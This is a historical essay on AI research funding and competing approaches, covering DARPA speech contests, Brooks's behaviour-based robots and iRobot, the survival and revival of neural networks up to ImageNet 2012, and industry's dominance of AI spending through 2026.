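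Haigh argues that the slump helped, because the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones. But Pearl started during the boom, when expert systems had plenty of money, so the slump cannot explain why his idea appeared, though it may well explain why it met so little resistance. Grants for the older kind of AI were getting scarce, and researchers who had spent years on expert systems could still use much of that experience, since a Bayesian network also relied on a specialist's knowledge and replaced the part of the old systems that people trusted least.

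Pearl's networks had little in common with IBM's speech models except probability. A specialist could read a Bayesian network and question any arrow in it, while the thousands of numbers in a speech model corresponded to nothing a linguist would recognize. Pearl later criticized systems descended from the big-data approach as "just fitting a curve to data". Both lines of research turned to probability at about the same time, in different settings and for different reasons, which is better evidence of the approach's merit than the contests alone.

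### What the contests left out

The National Research Council praises the annual tests for spreading good techniques quickly but adds that they "may also have narrowed the scope of approaches taken". Every group could see which method had won and copy it by the next year. The council reports that critics saw the tests as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research than it once had.

People who lived through the change still disagree about it. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). The older ones remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came with no required results, and a small community that judged a program by whether it did something no machine had done before. Some missed that willingness to take risks and complained that nobody would fund ideas that did poorly in their first tests. Others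 thought judging systems by scores had freed the field from methods that people liked for their elegance but that did not work well.

The complaint that contests narrowed research is most convincing for work that could not be scored. A contest that counted correct words gave no credit for a program's attempts to explain its reasoning, so groups that depended on contest money had little reason to build such programs. Among methods that learn from data, however, the narrowing was slight before 2000. Koch and Peterson traced five of these methods through 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 and found that several were active at once until about 2013. Bayesian networks, decision trees and neural networks all had supporters in the 1990s. Their scores were fairly close with the computers and data of the time, and journal editors and theorists still valued other qualities, such as learning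 from few examples.

DARPA's contests could also compare only methods that someone had already paid to develop. The agency learned in 1987 that hidden Markov models beat hand-written rules, but it could have started to find that out in 1976 if it had kept funding Dragon. IBM did much of the work in between, when there were no government contests and its program needed an hour to process each sentence.

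## Behaviour-based robotics, 1985 to the 2000s

In the mid-1980s, as speech researchers replaced rules with statistics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked symbolic AI from another direction. Brooks, who had just joined the MIT faculty, thought robots spent too much time reasoning. DARPA had moved money away from SRI's robots in the 1970s, but most mobile robots still followed Shakey's design. Brooks's alternative relied on simple sense-and-act routines and became behaviour-based AI. Its methods reached millions of homes, but by the late 1990s it was hardly a separate school any more.

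### Robots that planned first

Shakey sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned its actions inside the model, and then acted. The Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse worked the same way. Brooks complained in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that all three were extremely slow, although they used the most powerful computers available and worked in simplified surroundings where almost nothing moved. Most of the computing went into perception and model-building.

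According to Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), the Cart took about 15 minutes to travel one metre. Outdoors, shadows moved during that time and confused it. Shakey operated among large blocks in matte colours, under careful lighting. Its experimenters sometimes had someone secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Researchers assumed that a robot that could handle a still world could later learn to handle a changing one, but nobody ever extended any of the three robots in this way.

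Brooks had been working in the same style. In *A Mobile Robot Project* (Brooks, 1985), a working paper from February of that year, he still promised maps and "explicit models of all uncertainties". He later recalled being buried in the mathematics of how wrong his programs might be about the world. Then he considered insects, which get around well with very few neurons. He concluded that evolution must have begun with simple connections between perception and action, and by September he had a new design.

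### Avoid, wander, explore

Brooks called the design the "subsumption architecture". In a robot like Shakey, nothing works until every stage works, from sensing through to motor control. Brooks instead built one complete behaviour, tested it thoroughly, and never changed it. He then added another behaviour as a layer on top. All the layers run at once. A higher layer can read a lower layer's data and replace one of the lower layer's signals with its own, which Brooks called "suppression". When the higher layer stops sending, the lower layer's signal gets through again.

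His first robot, Allen, had twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes, and three layers:

1. The "avoid" layer treats each object that the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away. The force falls with the square of the distance. The layer adds up the forces and, if the total is large enough, moves the robot in that direction. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is directly ahead.
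2. The "wander" layer picks a random direction every ten seconds or so, adds it to the forces from the first layer, and sends the sum to the motors in place of that layer's command. The stopping reflex keeps working.
3. The "explore" layer waits until the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It blocks wandering, looks for a distant open space, and sends that direction in place of the random one. Obstacles still bend the robot's path, so the layer uses the turning of the wheels to measure how far the robot has gone and corrects its heading.

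If a person stands 1 metre behind the robot and a wall is 2 metres ahead, the person pushes the robot forward with a force of 1 and the wall pushes it back with a force of 0.25.

| Layers running | Total of the forces | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.75 forward | Straight ahead, away from the person |
| Avoid and wander | 0.75 forward and 1 to the right, a random choice | 53 degrees to the right |
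| Avoid, wander and explore | 0.75 forward and 1 to the left, towards a distant doorway | 53 degrees to the left |

If the explore layer fails, the robot goes back to wandering. If the wander layer fails too, it still moves out of people's way. No layer stores a lasting map of the room that could go out of date.

Brooks's robot Allen spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) reported no collisions but admitted that the people around the robot had been careful to move slowly. Two people could herd it through a doorway by walking towards it. Sometimes a sonar error gave it a goal behind a wall, and it stopped where the attraction of the goal balanced the repulsion of the wall, until the explore layer chose another goal a few seconds later.

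"A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot", published by Rodney Brooks in 1986, proposed eight levels of competence, including making maps, reasoning about objects and planning changes to the world. His robot Allen reached only the first three, and the third used sonar because the vision program was unfinished. Both reviewers recommended rejecting the paper, but the journal's editor, George Bekey, published it anyway.

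Brooks soon claimed much more than his robot Allen had demonstrated. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that a robot with good sensors hardly needs symbols, because "the world is its own best model". He wrote that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense well, while people have farmed for about 19,000 years and written for about 5,000. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can get around. He considered the objection that evolution may have sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case AI could start with symbols, but replied that symbolic robots performed worse than his own. His robots were better at crossing a room, but they had not attempted anything that required much reasoning.

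Critics thought Brooks rejected internal models altogether. *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), a history of one of his papers, quotes his reply that he rejected only the traditional kinds and that a robot could hold "partial models of the world". One of his group's robots, Toto, built a map. When it found a new landmark, one of its behaviours began to represent that place and formed links to the behaviours for neighbouring places.

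### Who paid, and whether the slump helped

*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), the first version of the subsumption paper, lists ARPA funding through two ONR contracts. It also lists an IBM faculty award, a grant from the System Development Foundation and equipment from Motorola. Judging by their numbers, the ONR contracts date from 1980 and 1982, before Brooks joined the MIT faculty, so the agencies cannot have awarded them for his idea.

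Patrick Winston, the laboratory's director, had probably arranged the contracts for the whole group. In MIT Technology Review's *Patrick Winston*, his colleague Berthold Horn recalls these "umbrella contracts" and "a lot of freedom for researchers in the lab". Winston had left neural networks out of his textbook, but the money he raised probably helped pay for an attack on symbolic AI.

By 1990 Brooks's sponsors were DARPA, ONR and the research centres of Hughes, Siemens and Mazda. His papers from these years do not list NASA, though its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) later ran related software on its own robot. Some of the MIT robots needed little money. Tom and Jerry were toy cars, each with its whole program on one small chip. Squirt weighed 50 grams and ran on 1,300 bytes of code.

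Haigh's argument in Communications of the ACM that the slump made room for new ideas is only partly true of Brooks, as it is of Pearl. Brooks changed course in 1985, while attendance at AI conferences was still rising towards its 1986 peak, and he funded the new work with money from the boom years. The slump did give him a more receptive audience. His 1990 essay opened by citing failing AI companies and shrinking conferences as signs that symbolic research had lost its way. In 1991 the main international AI conference gave him its Computers and Thought award, and in 1997 he succeeded Winston as head of the MIT laboratory.

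Roboticists had a more direct reason to be interested in Brooks's work, which was the speed of his robots. Gat, a JPL researcher who had designed a competing system, recalls in the review *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that planning robots were still "pondering their plans" while Brooks's sped around the laboratory. Interest grew quickly from the mid-1980s, before the slump had fully begun.

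### Vacuum cleaners and bomb disposal

In 1990, Brooks founded a company, later named iRobot, with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, two colleagues from the MIT laboratory. It spent much of the decade on a six-legged walking robot for researchers. According to *Test for iRobot*, a news report on its share sale, the company's big break was a 1998 DARPA grant that led to PackBot, a small tracked robot that soldiers used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The company released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002.

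That year iRobot earned slightly more from contracts ($7.2 million) than from products ($7.0 million), according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2005). Two years later products brought in $82 million and contracts $12 million. The company had sold 1.2 million Roombas by then or soon after, but its accumulated losses had reached $34 million by mid-2005. A later iRobot annual report describes much of the company's research as government funded, so defence money contributed to the vacuum cleaner even though households bought it.

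The Roomba is better evidence for Brooks's ideas than PackBot. In *Top Five Robotics "Hits" of the 2000s*, Brooks described the military's ground robots as "supervisory controlled", meaning that a person directed them, and the home cleaners as autonomous. PackBot shows that the founders could build a tough machine. A Roomba has to deal with furniture, pets and people without help, and customers who bought one with their own money could return it if it got stuck.

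iRobot went bankrupt in December 2025. Fortune's *Roomba parent company iRobot files for bankruptcy* (2025) gives the main causes as the collapse of a $1.7 billion sale to Amazon, American tariffs and debt, none of which depends on how a robot's software works. Demaitre (2026), in *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*, reports that the company had sold more than 50 million devices by the time its Chinese manufacturer, Picea, took it over.

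### Artificial life

For a few years behaviour-based robotics seemed likely to become part of a larger field, artificial life, which studies living systems by building imitations of them. Christopher Langton had originated the field, and the Santa Fe Institute promoted it as part of a new science of complexity. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for processor time and storage. Ray claimed that the programs' numbers rose and fell in the same patterns as biological populations.

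In his 1996 AI textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named artificial life as one of three main approaches, alongside symbolic AI and connectionism. He used the term broadly, to include Brooks's robots as well as genetic algorithms, which improve a set of trial solutions by repeatedly recombining the best ones.

Haigh writes that artificial life then "fizzled" as a unifying field, as cybernetics had decades earlier, while the simulation of biological processes continued under the name of systems biology. He does not say why, but losing a sponsor is not the obvious explanation, since an institute supported the field. Its parts had little in common besides biology. Someone improving a Roomba had no particular use for Tierra, and an engineer could use a genetic algorithm without being interested in living things.

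### Why the school disappeared

The success of robots that learn their own control came too late to explain why behaviour-based robotics was replaced. According to Gat, most of the field had already settled on a different successor by 1998. As late as 2018, Brooks described the use of neural networks to control robots as a small, non-mainstream effort, mostly in simulation, though learned control has advanced a great deal since.

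The lack of a dedicated funder also explains little. No sponsor appears to have run a programme specifically for behaviour-based AI, but Brooks had several sponsors at once, and there is no sign that any of them cut him off, as sponsors of neural network research had done in the 1960s. A funder could still have helped by organising a common evaluation, and the history of robot mapping suggests what effect that might have had.

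In late 1984 Brooks and Raja Chatila, a researcher in Toulouse, independently worked out that when a robot recognises a landmark it has seen before, it can correct its estimates of everywhere it has been in between. Brooks soon turned to subsumption. By 1991 Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard at Oxford had given the idea a much better statistical form, now called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. Brooks attributes its rapid progress to a well-defined problem, cheap robots (many of them from iRobot) and research groups that competed on performance. SLAM later became part of the basis for self-driving cars. Brooks's criticism of model-building was therefore fair given the results of 1985, but he underestimated the method's potential.

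Subsumption had no comparable agreed test, so it was hard to show that one subsumption robot was better than another, or to tell which ideas to keep. Brooks called the habit of judging a system by its most obscure cases "puzzlitis", and he had some reason to object, since a robot that handles rare cases may be worse at ordinary ones.

The strongest evidence about whether subsumption could scale comes from Herbert, the most ambitious subsumption robot, which wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviours did not signal to one another. When the wheels stopped, the arm began to search, and when something passed between the fingers, the hand closed. If someone handed Herbert a can, it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Brooks presented this as a success in 1990. Gat, who had some interest in finding fault, wrote that there was no record of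 Herbert completing the whole task flawlessly, and that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried the method and found that it was not modular enough. Upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could require redesigning the whole controller. DEC had much the same trouble with XCON's rules. Hartley also found that a lower layer sometimes ought to override a higher one, and that similar-looking situations could call for different actions depending on what had happened before. Brooks himself had written in 1990 that nobody yet knew how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate.

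Other roboticists kept the reflexes and added what was missing. Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, collected foam coffee cups and took them to a light. Its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them, and it completed dozens of trials without failing, though its task was easier than Herbert's. Giving it a new task required rewriting the program. Around 1991, three groups arrived more or less independently at the same solution, a three-part design. Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert, led one of them.

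In such a design, a robot sent to fetch a cup from another room has a bottom layer of fast routines such as "follow the wall" and "go through the doorway". A middle layer chooses among them, remembers what has happened, and tries again if the robot misses the door. A planner at the top works out the route while the other two keep the robot moving. Memory helps because sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and return no echo, and a purely reactive robot may then drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier.

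Brooks dismissed the hybrids in 1991, saying that they had only postponed the limits of symbolic reasoning a little. But by 1998 Gat called the three-layer hybrid the de facto standard. In 2018 Brooks said that other people had developed subsumption into "behaviour trees", branching structures that select a robot's next action. He said that they control characters in two thirds of the world's video games, as well as drones and factory robots. He also pointed to Cheetah 3, an MIT robot that climbed stairs without cameras because fast low-level routines corrected each leg when it slipped.

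Scaling and absorption are therefore part of the same explanation. Researchers adopted the reactive layer because it worked, and added memory and planning because that layer alone was not enough. iRobot did something similar with later Roombas, which store a map of the home so that owners can choose which rooms to clean.

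## How neural networks lived outside AI, 1970 to 2012

Neural networks lost most of their American sponsors before 1970 and disappeared from AI textbooks, yet they became the field's leading method some forty years later. In between, researchers in psychology, neuroscience, physics and engineering worked on them, and the opinion of AI's funders mattered much less in those fields. Behaviour-based robotics, by contrast, stopped being a separate school even though it had several sponsors.

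### Other people's departments

Perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide were working on neural networks in the early 1970s, according to *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991). Many studied the brain or the mind. Olazaran found that this work was relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States, where symbolic AI was more dominant. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections might arrange themselves into orderly maps. James Anderson, Teuvo Kohonen and Willshaw built associative memories, networks that recall a whole stored item from a part of it. A psychologist could value such a model because it resembled human memory, even if a conventional program would have stored the items more reliably.

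Engineers had practical reasons to keep working on neural networks, since Bernard Widrow's learning rule was already used in antennas and telephone equipment. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, cited by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, argues that pattern recognition had always been a largely separate community, with much of its work done in engineering schools. The neural network specialists whom Haigh met at Manchester in the 1990s had trained in electrical engineering and physics, so much of the mathematics would have been familiar to them. *Neural Networks* (Jordan and Bishop, 1996) describes many of the field's methods as generalizations of techniques from statistics, signal processing and control theory.

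Rappa and Debackere (1990), in *International survey of the neural network research community*, asked about 700 researchers for their original disciplines. Electrical engineering accounted for 34.2 percent, physical science for 19.2 percent, computer science for only 17.8 percent, and psychology and cognitive science together for 5.4 percent. Olazaran warns that these figures do not describe the early years, because three quarters of the respondents had entered the field since 1984. They are better evidence of where the recruits of the 1980s came from.

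Researchers were isolated from one another because they worked in so many departments. In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton, who had trained in psychology and AI, organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California. Anderson told Olazaran that "people were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". In 1981 David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, helped form the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group there. Around 1970 Rumelhart had taught from both *Perceptrons* and a book of symbolic AI papers edited by Minsky, and had chosen the symbolic approach. He turned to networks after struggling to explain everyday understanding with symbolic data structures.

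Physicists brought prestige to neural networks. In 1982 John Hopfield of the California Institute of Technology described a network by analogy with a magnetic material, in which each atom points up or down and influences the others until the material settles into a stable arrangement. Hopfield treated the atoms as units and the stable arrangements as memories, so a network that started with part of a memory would settle into the whole of it. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who wrote an early textbook, estimated that Hopfield and his first converts had brought in about a third of the people in the field by the beginning of 1986. Two other researchers had circulated a related result in 1981 but attracted much less notice. Hopfield thought his work got more attention partly because physicists already knew him from earlier research.

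### How back-propagation trains a hidden unit

The research groups of the 1960s got stuck because they had no rule for training hidden units. Back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986, solves this by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the network's error.

The method requires a different kind of unit from Rosenblatt's. His units jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change to a weight usually left the output unchanged and didn't show which way to adjust the weight. The output of the 1986 units rises smoothly, from nearly 0 for a large negative total, to 0.5 for a total of 0, to nearly 1 for a large positive total. The slope of this curve, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the total, is the output times (1 − the output).

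Take a network with one input, two hidden units, A and B, and one output unit. The input is 1, and the output should also be 1. The weights from the input to A and B are 0. The weight from A to the output unit is 2, and the weight from B is −2.

1. Run the network forwards. A and B each have a total of 0, so each outputs 0.5. The output unit's total is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so it also outputs 0.5, which is 0.5 too low.
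2. Calculate the output unit's error signal by multiplying the error by the slope. The slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the signal is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
3. Pass the signal back. Multiply it by the weight that connects each hidden unit to the output, and then by the hidden unit's own slope. A's signal is 0.125 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and B's is 0.125 × (−2) × 0.25 = −0.0625. A should have been a little higher and B a little lower.
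4. Change every weight. Multiply the error signal of the unit at the receiving end by the value that the connection carried and by a step size, which is 4 here to keep the numbers round.

| Connection | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0 | 4 × 0.0625 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Input to B | 0 | 4 × (−0.0625) × 1 = −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A to output | 2 | 4 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 2.25 |
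| B to output | −2 | 4 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1.75 |

With the new weights, the same input gives an output of about 0.62 instead of 0.5. The program repeats these steps for all the examples, usually many times. In a larger network, a hidden unit adds up the signals from every unit it feeds, and the same calculation continues back through every layer. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward one. Without it, a researcher would have to change one weight at a time and rerun the whole network after each change.

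Early demonstrations were small. One network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training steps. Another needed 45,200 to learn to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were active. Minsky and Papert asked in 1988 whether this was a good or bad result. They also noted that the training method moves only in small downhill steps, so it can get stuck at weights that any small change would make worse.

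NETtalk, a network built by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, learned to pronounce English text. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, and trained for about 12 hours on an ordinary laboratory computer. It got 95 percent right on the words it had trained on and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, pronounced English better. But NETtalk took one summer to develop, while the comparable part of DECtalk took three years, according to its main designer.

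### Could it have come earlier?

Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962 but lacked the mathematics to make it work. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, had worked out the mathematics by the early 1970s. By his account, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, and Minsky was not interested. Minsky remembered the visit and told Olazaran he had thought the method impractical because it learned slowly and tended to get stuck. Werbos's thesis committee did not accept the work until he applied it to political forecasting.

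Around 1981, Charles Smith, who directed a computing centre at MIT, turned down Werbos's request to support a project on training neural networks. Smith then joined the System Development Foundation, which financed the PDP group and gave Rodney Brooks a grant. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached the PDP group by word of mouth. Rumelhart denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until after the 1986 work came out.

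Werbos's method survived in another field as a forecasting tool, but few neural network researchers knew about it. Control engineers had used related calculations in the 1960s, and by 1985 David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had each developed a similar technique.

Papert told Olazaran that anybody could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert is probably right about the exclusive-or network, which had only a handful of weights. Minsky's point is stronger for NETtalk, which had more than 18,000 weights. A modest grant to Werbos might have brought back-propagation into use a decade earlier, but most of the results would have been on toy problems.

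### The boom of 1986 to 1988

Rappa and Debackere (1989), in *The emergence of a new technology*, used a database of 2,740 abstracts to estimate that the neural network community grew from about 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. The true total was probably higher, since a mailing list they later compiled from the publications of 1988 and 1989 had more than 3,000 names.

About 60 people attended a neural network meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985, and 160 went to its successor in Snowbird, Utah, a year later. A speaker at Snowbird mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963. Widrow was in the audience, but nobody recognised him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. A San Diego conference in June 1987 attracted 1,500 people by one count and nearly 2,000 by another.

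Money was arriving too, although less evenly. In *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, Pennisi reported that industry was spending millions of dollars and that some courses were turning graduate students away. But in *Funding?*, a letter in The Scientist, the founder of a small company disputed the idea that investors loved such start-ups. The founder found venture capitalists "remarkably unenthusiastic" and was paying the bills with the family's own money.

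DARPA had backed symbolic AI for a quarter of a century, so its interest mattered more than any investor's. In 1987 its Tactical Technology Office asked for position papers on neural networks and received almost 300. It then commissioned a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. Widrow directed the study, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory managed it. The steering committee included George Heilmeier, a former director of DARPA. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the panels three questions: what neural networks were good for, how anybody knew, and how well other techniques did the same job.

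One panel surveyed 77 applications and described 11 of them in depth, according to the final report (DARPA, 1989). Widrow wrote in his overview that "hype and extravagant claims" were damaging the field's reputation among scientists, and that it still had to prove itself on important problems. Even so, the study led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million, and the trade paper EE Times reported that Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had commissioned the study, called the technology more important than the atom bomb.

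DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. The agency described the programme as exploratory. It aimed partly to compare neural networks with symbolic AI, signal processing and control theory on problems such as recognizing military targets and continuous speech. The agency's deputy director for research conceded that theory did not yet show whether large networks would do well on large problems. Keeping the programme small and testing rival methods on the same problems was a sensible response to that uncertainty, especially after the agency's experience with Strategic Computing.

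The timing suggests that federal money did not create the boom. In February 1988, when the field had already grown several times over, Widrow wrote that government agencies were funding it only "at low levels". Staff at many companies were meeting at lunchtime or after work to study neural networks on their own. DARPA's projects were not due to start until July 1989. By then most of the large American science agencies had neural network programmes, so federal money probably helped to sustain the growth.

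Rappa and Debackere also asked researchers about their motives, comparing pioneers, the quarter of respondents who had entered the field earliest, with those who came later. Available funding had influenced the pioneers less, and intellectual interest had influenced them more. Pioneers planned to stay for more than ten years, while the others planned to stay for two to five. Nearly 70 percent of the pioneers working in universities had started as students, who had no reputation to lose and less need of a grant. But the survey reached only people who were still publishing in 1988 and 1989, so it missed anyone who had wanted to continue in the 1970s but had run out of money.

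### The digit reader and the second lean period

Bell Labs, AT&T's research centre, started working on recognising handwritten digits in the mid-1980s. The U.S. Postal Service wanted to automate the reading of ZIP codes and supplied the training images. LeCun joined the laboratory in 1988 and developed convolutional networks, which suit images particularly well.

In a convolutional network, each hidden unit receives signals from only a small patch of the image, and units that look at different patches share the same weights. Suppose the image has 20 by 20 points, like the Mark 1's retina. A unit connected to the entire image needs 400 weights. A detector for a slanted stroke that covers 5 by 5 points needs only 25, and the network can apply it at all 256 positions where it fits. Because these positions share weights, an example of the stroke in one place helps the network detect it everywhere,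 which doesn't happen in a simple perceptron.

After successful field trials, NCR built the digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Like IBM with speech recognition, AT&T paid for years of development because it wanted a specific product. Bell Labs also designed special chips for neural networks.

This success did not spread to many other tasks. Digits come in only ten kinds, and the post office had a great many examples of them. Few other tasks had so many examples, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, lack of data was the main obstacle left once computers had improved. Other learning methods of the 1990s also scored about as well on the problems researchers could test. Haigh recalls that students of the mid-1990s found neural networks new and exciting, but the subject stayed marginal until the 2010s.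 Russell and Norvig covered it in one of the 27 chapters of their standard textbook.

The second decline did far less damage than the first. By then the field had its own journals and an annual conference on neural information processing, founded in 1987, so a young researcher could build a career without the approval of AI researchers. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested.

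Some of the leading researchers worked in Canada. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon University for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan. Yoshua Bengio, who had worked with LeCun on the cheque reader, led a group in Montreal. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme on neural networks, which Hinton directed.

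CIFAR's contribution to the revival of neural networks is hard to separate from that of the universities, which were already paying the professors' salaries. Its programme began when neural networks were out of fashion, which makes it a natural example for people who believe in small, patient grants, but neither Haigh nor IEEE Spectrum mentions it in explaining the revival. LeCun's group at New York University and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano, Switzerland, were also developing new algorithms and types of network. Schmidhuber's group in particular shows that the work could continue outside the Canadian circle.

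The first sign that the lean period was ending came from speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft to apply neural networks to transcription. Within months, he and two graduate students had matched a system the company had developed for more than ten years. Another of his students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

### ImageNet, 2012

The ImageNet competition challenged programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using more than a million images, or over 1,000 per category on average. The Stanford Research Institute had trained Minos, its 1960s neural network machine, on five slides per category.

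Hinton entered the 2012 contest with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their program, AlexNet, was a convolutional network with many layers and 650,000 units. It ran on graphics processing units, chips that companies such as Nvidia had developed for video games. Drawing a game scene and running a neural network both require the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, so the chips happened to suit neural networks too. Nvidia had noticed that scientists were using the chips for other work and had released CUDA, software that made this much easier. Krizhevsky used it to write AlexNet.

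In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet had an error rate of 15 percent, while the second-best entry had 26 percent. Almost every contestant used neural networks the next year. By 2017 many entries had error rates of about 5 percent, and the organisers ended the contest.

The basic method was old. Back-propagation dated from 1986 at the latest, and LeCun had trained convolutional networks at Bell Labs. Hinton's group had added several techniques, but the chips and the data had changed most since the cheque reader. The sponsors of neural network research had contributed little to either, since video-game players had paid for the chips and people had filled the web with photographs. If DARPA had spent the full $390 million from 1989, it would have trained more researchers, but it could not have bought a million labelled web photographs or a cheap graphics chip.

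Every contestant in the 2012 ImageNet contest had the same images, and anyone could buy the graphics chips that Hinton's group used. Some competitors entered specialised algorithms they had refined for years. Hinton's group won because its members had kept training networks with many layers while most of the field worked on other methods. Years of modest support had made such a group possible, but it won in 2012 rather than 1996 because the necessary hardware and data had become available. The loss of any single group would probably have delayed the result by only a few years, because several people had invented back-propagation independently and other neural network programs were winning contests in recognising traffic signs and screening possible drugs. If all the groups had closed in the 1990s, the chips and photographs would still have arrived, but someone would first have had to relearn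 how to train the networks.

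## Industry money and the narrowing of AI research, 2012 to 2026

After AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, technology companies began hiring neural network researchers and buying their start-ups. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 for between $400 million and $600 million, according to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), a dissertation based on interviews with 12 researchers. Even allowing for inflation, that price is comparable to the cost of the full eight-year programme proposed for the whole American field after Widrow's study for DARPA.

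### Who pays now

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) compares the $1.5 billion that the US government allocated to AI in 2021, excluding defence, with the $340 billion that companies worldwide spent. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one government's civilian budget against the spending of companies in every country.

Corporate investment totals are also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the 2025 figure at $581.7 billion, 130 percent more than in 2024. But $214 billion of that went to mergers and acquisitions, which pay a company's previous owners and need not fund any research.

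OpenAI spent $5.8 billion on computing power in 2024, according to figures that the research group Epoch AI compiled from public reports. The US government spent about $5.9 billion on all its AI grants and contracts that year. In 2025 OpenAI's computing bill rose to $16.3 billion, split almost evenly between research and running models for users.

The Defense Department, through ARPA, once supplied most American AI funding, but it provided only 2.2 percent of federal AI grants in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, each provided roughly 40 percent.

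The Defense Department now funds AI mainly through contracts. Federal commitments to AI contracts rose from $261 million in 2022 to $675 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value of the 2026 contracts, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. Much of this money buys services from companies, whereas ARPA in the 1960s paid universities to do research with few specific objectives.

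University researchers depend on civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation, whose budget the White House proposed cutting by more than half in 2025. Congress rejected most of that cut for 2026, but the foundation had already cancelled many grants. The cuts had little to do with the results of AI research, so they count as a funding shock, although a smaller one than the White House intended.

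Immigration policy may also matter. Non-residents earned 55 percent of American doctorates in AI-related software subjects in 2024, and Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the government has revoked student visas and discouraged enrolment from abroad.

### Models, papers and PhDs

Companies dominate some parts of AI research far more than others.

| Measure | Companies | Universities |
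|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025, worldwide | 92% | 1% |
| AI papers published in 2024, worldwide | 11% | 68% |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs in 2024, US and Canada | 63% | 32% |

Epoch AI selects "notable" AI models by hand, based on advances in performance, historical importance or many citations. Companies made 87 of the 95 models it selected for 2025, and a university made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42.

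Cost is the main reason university labs have fallen behind companies in building large models. Ahmed and colleagues found that company models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than university models. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has since grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that bought no new chips for three years would see its share of that capacity shrink by a factor of about 36.

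Hiring has been less one-sided. In 2010 companies hired 76 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, and universities hired 72. By 2022 the companies' share had risen to 77 percent. It has since fallen because university hiring rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while company hiring hardly changed. Many of these university jobs may be temporary, but the figures do not support the idea that universities are running out of AI researchers.

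Universities also still write most of the papers. Company papers used to have more influence than their number suggests. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that company-funded papers grew in number and citations, but were also more insular and cited more recent work.

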